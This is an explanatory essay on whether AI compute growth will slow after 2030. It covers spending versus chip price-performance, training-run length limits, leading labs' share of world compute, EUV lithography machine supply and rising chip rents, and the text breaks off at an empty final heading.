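# Will hardware price-performance limit AI progress after 2030?

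## What drives the growth of AI computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn and run on chips that do enormous numbers of arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, written FLOP/s. "Compute" means both computing capacity and the total number of operations used to train or run a model. The chips that supply it are called accelerators, or AI chips, and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Because these chips differ a good deal in speed, analysts usually count capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the leading chip of 2023) that would supply the same amount.

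During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a task. Developers also use a great deal of compute for experiments to find out which methods deserve a big training run. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development and is the source of most public figures on compute. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its research compute for experiments than for final training runs.

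The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times their average speed, times the length of the run in seconds. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws on leaked data, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI puts that run at 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), so each chip must have averaged roughly 100 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI also lists GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 therefore used more than 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which works out to growth of a little over four times a year.

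Price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of hardware buys (in FLOP/s per dollar), has improved by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 a year, though estimates vary with the method. Cheaper computing therefore explains only part of the fourfold annual growth in AI computing power. Companies made up the difference mainly by connecting more chips in bigger clusters, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* found for the period since 2018, and to a lesser extent by running them for longer. Whether hardware price-performance will limit AI progress after 2030 depends on how long these other sources of growth can last.

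### Breaking the growth into its parts

For a developer's total compute, two factors are enough:

*growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance*

If a developer spends 2.4 times as much each year as the year before, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, its computing power grows about 3.4 times a year (2.4 × 1.4). Measured by logarithms, because growth factors multiply, spending accounts for 72% of that growth and price-performance for 28%. If spending levels off, the developer's computing power grows only 1.4 times a year.

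The identity best fits a company that rents its chips, provided "price-performance" means computing power per dollar of rent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. Rents can diverge from hardware prices for a time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% that year. For a company that buys its chips, the identity gives the growth in the computing power it adds each year, not in its total stock. Because last year's chips still work, the stock can keep growing for years on a flat budget.

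A single training run needs two more factors:

*growth in a run's compute = growth in the developer's compute × growth in the share given to the run × growth in the run's duration*

If the developer in the example holds the share steady but lets its next run last 1.4 times as long, the run will use about 4.7 times as much compute. The share can also shrink, which is the main reason individual models stray from the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less compute in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data) than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier GPT pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would probably have tied up about half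 of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Further training after pretraining, to make models better at reasoning, offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

He also calculated that releasing a model one hundred times larger every two years would require compute to grow tenfold each year, which he thought unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth, which he called ambitious but perhaps feasible.

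### Growth rates in late 2026

The computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the signs of this statistically insignificant, and the data end before Nvidia booked any sales of its new Rubin chips. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, with about 65% more chips and more computing power per chip.

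The stock of chips has grown faster than annual sales. It roughly tripled in 2025 because each recent year's sales were so large relative to all earlier sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

Most of the growth in the world's total AI computing power comes from higher spending. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure (money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI puts the improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year. Together, these would multiply computing power by about 2.2 each year, slightly below the measured 2.5. The gap would close if chips took a growing share of the expenditure or improved faster than their long-run average.

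The leading developers' compute spending is growing faster than this. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was roughly quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI's figures can be used to check this identity. Spending growth of 3 times a year and price-performance growth of 1.35 times should give compute growth of about 4 times. OpenAI has also disclosed that the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Using chip specifications, Epoch AI converts this into a rise from 103,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 17 times in two years, which is also about 4 times a year. The two series cover different years, so the agreement is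 looser than it looks, but it suggests that the numbers are roughly right. The same multiplication with Anthropic's spending growth gives compute growth of more than 5 times a year, though the true figure may well be lower because of higher rents in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5 times a year, doubling every 5.2 months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6 times a year. This is the least reliable of the current growth rates, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025 and still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. A run that matched this trend in December 2026 would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did, but no developer has documented one. The fivefold rate describes 2020 to mid-2025 well but is an extrapolation after that.

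Data centre capacity is also a reason to treat fivefold annual growth in training runs with some care. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Runs that grow fivefold a year therefore have to use more of each site, spread across several sites, or last longer.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

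The duration of frontier training runs (those at or near the largest scale of their day) has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on the length of a run at around nine months.

Training runs are limited in length because chips and methods keep improving, while a run largely keeps the ones it starts with. A developer that wants the best model it can have by a certain date gets more months of computing by starting early, but better chips and methods by starting late. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year, meaning the same result needs a third of the compute, and that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. A month of training on a given budget is therefore worth about 4 times as much if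 the run starts a year later.

If *g* is the natural logarithm of the combined yearly improvement in chips and methods, then *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40. A run that lasts *L* years and must end on a fixed date achieves effective compute proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), where *L* is the time spent computing and e^(−*gL*) is the penalty for starting with older chips and methods. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*, which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In a longer run, the extra computing time adds less effective compute than starting later with better chips and methods would.

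So faster progress makes the best run shorter. With no hardware improvement, and methods still improving threefold, the same formula gives about 11 months. The calculation treats progress as smooth. New chips and methods actually arrive in jumps, but Epoch AI doubts that this changes the result much. The calculation also leaves out growth in budgets, on the grounds that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

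If the trend since 2020 continues, training runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. They may have stopped lengthening before then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, mentions signs that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If so, developers could still extend runs from two months to nine, but this one-time increase would multiply a run's compute by 4.5, about one year's growth at the current pace. After that, longer runs would no longer contribute a factor of 1.4 to annual growth, which would fall from fivefold to about 3.6 times unless developers compensated with more chips.

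### Why forecasts divide at 2030

Epoch AI concluded in the 2030 report that training compute could keep growing by 4 to 5 times a year until 2030 if investment keeps growing too. The largest training run would then use about 10^29 FLOP, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. The report examines the most commonly cited obstacles (data, electrical power, chip production, and delays in moving data between chips) and finds each of them hard but surmountable by 2030. That leaves investment as the main uncertainty. The strongest evidence on investment, the spending plans of developers and chip makers, extended only to 2028, so the figures for the last two years are extrapolated.

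In the *International AI Safety Report*, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated expert advisers, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that current trends are consistent with AI continuing to improve through 2030. But they think it plausible that progress over that period slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically because AI helps with AI research. They do not claim that compute growth is assured, and their forecast stops at 2030.

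The focus on 2030 partly reflects where the best-known studies stop, but it also has a basis in arithmetic. When Epoch AI wrote its 2030 report, a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity, and that capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. If runs stay the same length and the compute they use grows 4- to 5-fold a year, their share of capacity rises 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year, and a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about five to seven years. If capacity grows as fast as it did in 2025, that would take seven years or more. The real ceiling comes sooner because developers also need chips for other things.

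The same limit applies to whole companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two leading companies together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. From there they can grow only about as fast as the world total. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically, although its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judges finance unlikely to be the immediate limit.

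Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Some expect spending and shares to stop rising, which would slow compute growth to roughly the rate at which chips get cheaper and slow AI progress too. Others expect the supply of chips to limit growth first, making computing more expensive and possibly slowing growth below even that rate. A third group thinks AI progress can continue without cheaper hardware, through better methods, AI that does AI research, or the wealth that AI creates.

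## The view that compute growth will fall back to the rate at which chips get cheaper

Some forecasters argue that once developers stop raising their spending, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, calculated the consequences in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), which is still the clearest case for this view.

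### Nesov's calculation

Nesov compares training systems, the clusters that developers use for their largest runs, over several years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, which together could do 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s and reached 10^20 FLOP/s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, for about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is a rise of about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. (These speeds are for numbers stored in 16 bits; chips work faster with shorter numbers.)

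Part of the rise came from better value for money. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion, or about $45,000 per chip including its share of the servers and networking. A Blackwell chip cost about $55,000 on the same basis and was 2.5 times as fast. A dollar therefore bought about twice as much computing as two years earlier, an improvement of 1.42 times a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39 after inflation. The rest came from bigger budgets. Abilene's hardware cost $22 billion to $28 billion, continuing a rise of about 2.35 times a year in the cost of the largest system.

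If costs keep rising at that rate, the leading training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible, but the 2030 figure was probably impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. The $140 billion system would run at about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, roughly 2,000 times as fast as the system that trained GPT-4. If developers built it and then stopped raising their spending, all further growth would have to come from price-performance, which improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

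The number of years needed to multiply compute by *M*, at a growth factor of *g* a year, is ln *M* / ln *g*. Another 2,000-fold rise would therefore take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years. Developers would need until about 2050 to repeat what they had done between 2022 and 2028. The same formula gives the times for other growth rates:

| Growth in compute per year | What it corresponds to | Years for a 10-fold rise | Years for a 1,000-fold rise |
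|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Flat spending, hardware improving more slowly than its trend | 12.6 | 37.9 |
| 1.4 times | Flat spending, hardware on its trend | 6.8 | 20.5 |
| 1.5 times | Hardware on its trend, spending up about 7% a year | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| 3 times | Roughly the growth of the world's stock of AI chips in 2025 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When growth is slow, small differences in the rate matter a great deal. A 1,000-fold rise takes 17 years longer at 1.2x a year than at 1.4x. Growth could also fall below 1.4x. One reader of Nesov's post argued that chips improve because companies spend ever more on chip research, so flat chip sales would slow the hardware trend too. Nesov replied that he used the trend as an anchor because it had held for decades, often for reasons nobody had predicted, and that advances in chipmaking take many years, so research from the boom could still improve chips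 in the 2030s.

He also expected later increases in compute to help less, because developers will have run out of human-written text. He estimated that a model trained on the 2028 system would ideally learn from up to 1,400 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss and up to fifteen times with some benefit, but beyond 2030 more compute would mostly mean more repetition.

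On this view, AI progress will slow but not stop. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of notes, Nesov argues that AI capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into them. On that assumption, progress continues as long as compute grows exponentially, but if the growth rate falls to a third, the same improvement takes about three times as long. Nesov also noted that his original cost figures left out most of the buildings, power supply and cooling. At Abilene these cost about $15 billion, which raises the total to $40–45 billion. But buildings outlast chips, so a developer need not pay for them again with every new system.

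### How long leading developers can keep taking a larger share

Josh You of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 without assuming that spending will stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by using a growing share of its chips, and he expects them to run out of room to increase that share within a few years.

Leading AI developers still had room to increase their share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Newer estimates from Epoch AI, published in September 2026, put the compute of five of them (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.9 million. Josh You's best guess for all AI chips then in operation was 16 million H100-equivalents, so the five developers had about 38% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic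 together had about 18%. The uncertainty is large, especially for companies whose parents also use chips for advertising and cloud customers. DeepMind's compute, for example, could have been anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

In his illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and their stock quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, reaching 47% after three years and 84% after five. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grew only 2.7-fold a year, as newly installed compute did in 2025, the share would reach 44% after two years and 65% after three, at the end of 2028. The room to grow faster than the world's stock also runs out sooner if more companies compete for it. Five developers that together start with 38% and outgrow the world by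 a third each year would need every chip in a little over three years.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the faster version. In August 2026 he argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. According to a summary in The AI Corner, he assumes that their electrical capacity triples each year while the world's doubles. Their share of the world's capacity would then rise from 20% to about two thirds by the end of 2028.

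Taking a larger share may become expensive while it is still possible. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts already tie up much of the remaining capacity. To get more, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Josh You suspects that this price included a large premium. OpenAI's plans also suggest slower growth. It forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5 times a year from 2025, down from 3 times a year before.

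When the headroom runs out, compute growth first falls to the growth rate of the whole industry, which stays well above 2 times a year while capital expenditure rises 70% a year. It falls to 1.4 times a year only if spending levels off too. The argument that spending will level off rests on how large it would otherwise become. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At 70% growth, $1 trillion in 2027 becomes almost $5 trillion in 2030. The view is therefore strongest as a forecast of two successive slowdowns, the first likely around 2028 to 2030 and the second whenever investors stop paying for growth.

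### What happens to the stock of chips when spending is flat

Josh You did not expect progress to stall in 2029, partly because the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending is flat. Suppose, for example, that spending on chips has long grown by a factor of 1.7 a year, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and chips last five years. The stock of computing power then grows by a factor of 2.4 a year (1.7 × 1.4).

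If spending stops growing, each year's purchases still add 1.4 times as much computing power as the previous year's, while the chips that wear out date from five years earlier, when companies bought far less. The stock grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and about 1.5 in the third and fourth. Its growth doesn't fall to 1.4 until the fifth year.

Over those five years, the stock grows ninefold. If growth had dropped to 1.4 times a year immediately, the stock would have grown 5.4-fold. At the old rate, it would have grown 76-fold. The backlog of young chips adds about as much as an extra year and a half of growth at the slower rate. That would soften a slowdown in the early 2030s but make little difference to a forecast for 2040.

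Companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, would get this benefit directly. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, so for them a flat budget buys more compute only as fast as rents fall. Rents might fall faster than chip prices for a while, because owners would have a rapidly growing stock of chips to rent out to customers whose spending had stopped growing.

### Whether growing chip production adds to the 1.4

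One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* objected that Nesov had left out growth in chip production. The reader instead broke training compute into chip speed per unit of area, the total area of AI chips produced, the share of those chips used in the largest training run, and the length of that run. He estimated that training compute would grow about 3.3 times a year (1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5) over the following three years, close to Nesov's 3.55.

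He agreed that two of these sources would weaken. The share of chips used in one training run cannot rise forever, and production had been growing quickly because AI took up spare capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. But he expected production to grow 1.3 times a year in the long run and speed per area to improve 1.2 times a year. Together these would make compute grow 1.56 times a year, so another 2,000-fold rise would take 17 years instead of 22.6.

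Nesov answered that the size of a company's training system depends on its budget, not on the world's output of chips, but he accepted that budgets would probably not stay flat for two decades. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If AI spending grows by a similar factor after 2028, and a company can put two years of spending into one training system, the largest system of 2050 would cost $840 billion. The second 2,000-fold rise would then come earlier, in about 2045. Growth would average about 1.55 times a year, almost exactly the reader's figure, with spending growing 1.1 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times.

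He did not expect a smooth path to that average. He thought many AI companies might go bankrupt in the early 2030s, after which investment would recover from a lower base.

The two estimates give the same total but differ on costs. If speed per area improves only 1.2 times a year, a dollar must also buy about 17% more chip area each year for price-performance to improve 1.4 times. Nesov doubted that chip area would get cheaper, because advanced chips are becoming harder to make. If it didn't, price-performance would improve only 1.2 times a year, and spending would have to grow 1.3 times a year for compute to grow 1.56 times. Extra production therefore helps only if chip area gets cheaper or customers spend more. Lower profit margins would also help, but only once. Nesov estimated that eliminating them would save at most 2.8 of the 22.6 years.

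### What has changed since 2025

Nesov's forecast applies only if AI does not become a transformative commercial success. He wrote that he did not particularly expect the long slowdown he described but could not rule it out. One of his reasons for taking it seriously has not held up.

In 2025 he doubted how far reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed, would go. He cited a study in which such training made models better at solving problems in a few tries, but the original models overtook them when both were given more tries, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the test. Reinforcement learning seemed to bring out abilities a model already had without creating new ones. If so, pretraining would limit what models could do.

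This doubt is now out of date. In his later notes, Nesov describes how OpenAI used more reinforcement learning to make successive models stronger. He infers from prices and knowledge cutoffs that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 very likely share the same pretraining, although GPT-5.4 is notably more capable. He now thinks models are on course to learn, through reinforcement learning, to build new versions of themselves. But reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, so the limits on compute growth still constrain developers.

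His commercial condition also looks less secure. In the 2025 discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, he assumed that a company could earn about $100 billion a year from something mildly useful to everyone in the world. He thought this could support a $200 billion data centre project every two years, but not a trillion-dollar budget. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. A company that passes $100 billion a year would still need several times as much to pay for a $770 billion system.

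Nesov has since revised his timetable. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he assumes that a leading AI company will have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027, 17 in 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030. He estimates that pretraining the largest models will take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10^28 in 2028, 8 × 10^28 in 2029 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. These figures imply growth of about 4 times a year until 2029 and then about 1.7 times a year until 2031. They are for 8-bit operations, so their levels can't be compared with those in his 2025 calculation. The slowdown comes at about the same time as in that calculation but is less severe at first.

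Construction could also spread the slowdown over more years. xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's much larger Hyperion site. Another reader of Nesov's 2025 post guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use their existing hardware well.

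In a note from autumn 2026, Nesov described the slowdown in terms of models' parameter counts (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts). By his approximate figures, the largest practical models had 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will have 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. On this timeline, the first tenfold increase took one year, the next will take two, and the one after that four. He thinks each increase could improve capability by a similar amount, unless a breakthrough in methods changes the pattern.

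## The view that chip supply will bind first and computing will get dearer

Nesov expects compute growth to slow when companies stop raising their spending. Other analysts expect spending to keep rising faster than chip makers can increase supply, so that much of the extra money only raises the price of computing. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, made this case in a short essay in July 2026. Its figures are rough because he gave himself two hours to write it.

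### Where growth in chip supply comes from

Dwarkesh Patel assumes that AI computing capacity triples each year and splits that growth into three factors:

*1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (a larger share of advanced wafers) ≈ 3*

Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make many chips at once. Measured by logarithms, more than half of the growth in AI chip output has come from AI taking wafers from phones, PCs and other products, which can't continue once AI's share reaches 100%. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm process, the manufacturing technology that most new AI chips use, will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That increase is a factor of only about 1.4, and going from 86% to 100% would add a further factor of 1.16 at most. Once the share stops rising, output would grow only by the other two factors, 1.4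 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 a year, and a tenfold rise in yearly output would take 4.4 years instead of 2.1.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a historical account of the same limit. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to other designs. AI's computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because this existing production could be switched to AI chips, which can happen only once.

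AI may not run out of room to increase its share of wafers as early as 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, in 2025. It estimates that they used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and of the most important type of advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit. From 12%, AI's share of logic chips could grow 1.8-fold a year until about the middle of 2029.

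The two estimates differ mainly because SemiAnalysis counts only one manufacturing process. Apple bought most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nm. AI chips will follow later, so AI can again take capacity from other products there. This source of growth will probably fade over several years rather than stop at the end of 2027, but little of it is likely to be left by the 2030s.

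### How many chips the printing machines allow

The factor of 1.2 for new factories depends largely on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In March 2026, Dylan Patel estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* how much AI hardware these machines could support by 2030.

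He first worked out that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. About 3.5 machines would therefore need a year to make a gigawatt of chips.

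Chip makers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700 machines in 2030. The upper limit follows:

*gigawatts a year = machines × wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ passes per gigawatt*

If 700 machines each process 75 wafers an hour for 7,900 hours a year, and each gigawatt takes 2 million passes, the total is about 200 gigawatts a year. AI would get that much only if every machine were used for AI chips, which he does not expect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, about a quarter of the total.

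This limit leaves room for a lot of growth before 2030. Dylan Patel put new data-centre capacity in the United States at about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Reaching 200 gigawatts by 2030 would require 1.8-fold growth each year, and computing capacity would grow faster still if chips did more computing per watt. The limit matters more after 2030, because if ASML adds 100 machines a year to a stock of 700, the stock grows by only 14% a year.

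Spending more wouldn't remove the limit quickly. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so chip makers could easily pay more for the machines. But each machine contains extremely precise mirrors and moving parts that must line up to within a few nanometres, and only a few specialists make them. Building a chip factory also takes two to three years. Dylan Patel argues that suppliers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier booms and busts and don't believe AI developers' forecasts.

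### What ASML has said since

ASML's plans now exceed the March estimate. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would raise output to about 85 and then 110 machines, passing 100 two years earlier than Dylan Patel expected. In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that even this would not meet demand. ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

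The new plans raise the limit somewhat, but the machines' speed matters at least as much. The table applies Dylan Patel's method to different assumptions, starting from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026.

| Assumption | Machines at the end of 2030 | Upper limit, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel's estimate of March 2026 | 700 | 200 |
| ASML makes 65, 85 and 122 machines in 2026 to 2028, then 122 a year | 790 | 225 |
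| ASML raises output by 30% every year until 2030 | 860 | 245 |
| 122 machines a year from 2028, and the average machine handles 100 wafers an hour | 790 | 300 |

ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times Dylan Patel's figure, and will introduce a 260-wafer model in 2027. Factories don't reach these speeds when making real chips, because fine patterns need more light and many machines are older. Even so, Patel's estimate is probably too low, because it deliberately leaves out future gains in speed. Chip makers are also paying to speed up machines they already own. These upgrades were the main reason ASML's revenue from installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, €400 million more than it had forecast.

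The bottleneck has also changed. Dylan Patel stressed how hard it is to expand ASML's suppliers, especially Zeiss, which makes the optics. ASML says its suppliers are not the problem. Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reported in September on a note by JPMorgan analysts, which said the problem is ASML's own speed of assembly. Assembly should be easier to expand than precision mirror production, although the first part of ASML's new site in Eindhoven won't open until 2029.

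Production of EUV machines has fallen short of plans before. In 2022 ASML planned to have capacity for 90 a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, but it expects to ship only about 65 in 2026. Shipments also depend on orders, but customers are now asking for more machines than ASML can make, and some want to place orders for 2030.

### Other ways around the limit

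Chip makers could use fewer EUV passes per chip with ASML's newer High NA machines, which print finer details and can sometimes do in one pass what older machines do in several. Intel already uses High NA in production, and Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. For now, though, the JPMorgan analysts find that EUV use per chip is rising.

They could also make AI chips on older processes that need no EUV, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the March interview. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, does 312 trillion operations a second. The much newer B100 does slightly over 1,000 trillion with numbers of the same length. If that threefold gap were the only difference, older factories could add a lot of useful capacity.

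Dylan Patel answered that the practical gap is much larger, because AI models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. At one common response speed, he said, Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous Hopper generation, even though the two use closely related manufacturing processes. But if so much of the gain came from networking and design, a new chip made at 7 nm could copy some of it. He accepts that companies may turn to older processes if computing becomes valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use.

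New suppliers could emerge in the 2030s. Dylan Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to mass-produce them by then, since ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. New chip makers elsewhere would not relieve this shortage, because they would have to buy the same ASML machines. The case for a tight limit is therefore much stronger for 2027 to 2030 than for 2035, when chip factories and machine plants ordered today could be running.

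### Why better models could raise the rent of old chips

A chip normally loses value as better ones arrive. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and that $2 an hour was a reasonable rent in 2024. If companies could buy as many new chips as they wanted, Blackwell's much better value would cut that rent to about $1 in 2026, and Rubin would cut it to $0.70 in 2027.

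When new chips are scarce, the rent for an old chip depends on what a customer can earn with it. An H100 can produce more text per hour with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4 because the newer model needs less computing, and customers will pay more for the text because the model is better. Dylan Patel concluded in March that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier.

Dwarkesh Patel goes much further, arguing that if an H100 could run an AI as capable as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. He puts that at 15 times the July spot price (the price for immediate use without a long contract). The figure assumes that one H100 is enough to run such an AI. The usual comparison between chips and brains puts both at about 10^15 operations per second, but he called it hand-wavy in the March interview.

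He also points to Anthropic, whose revenue has grown tenfold in a year while its compute has roughly tripled. Revenue can outgrow compute only through higher profit margins, more expensive computing, or a larger share of chips serving customers. If revenue grew tenfold again on three times the compute, with chip rents and the share of chips serving customers unchanged, a margin of 80% would have to rise to 94%. He finds that implausible and expects chip owners to capture part of the gain by charging higher rents.

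Rents could rise even while chips keep improving. Suppose the world's yearly output of AI computing power grows 1.7-fold, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.4. If buyers also spend 1.7 times as much each year, as the largest cloud companies have been doing, a dollar buys no more computing than the year before, because higher prices cancel out the whole improvement in the chips. If spending grows 2.4-fold, a dollar buys about 30% less each year. Total computing power grows at the same rate in both cases, and the price affects only how it is divided among buyers.

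A rise in computing prices can reverse within months, while a slowdown in chip technology would last, so the distinction matters for forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel himself expects computing to become cheap again once robots can build chips and factories from raw materials.

### What happened to rents in 2026

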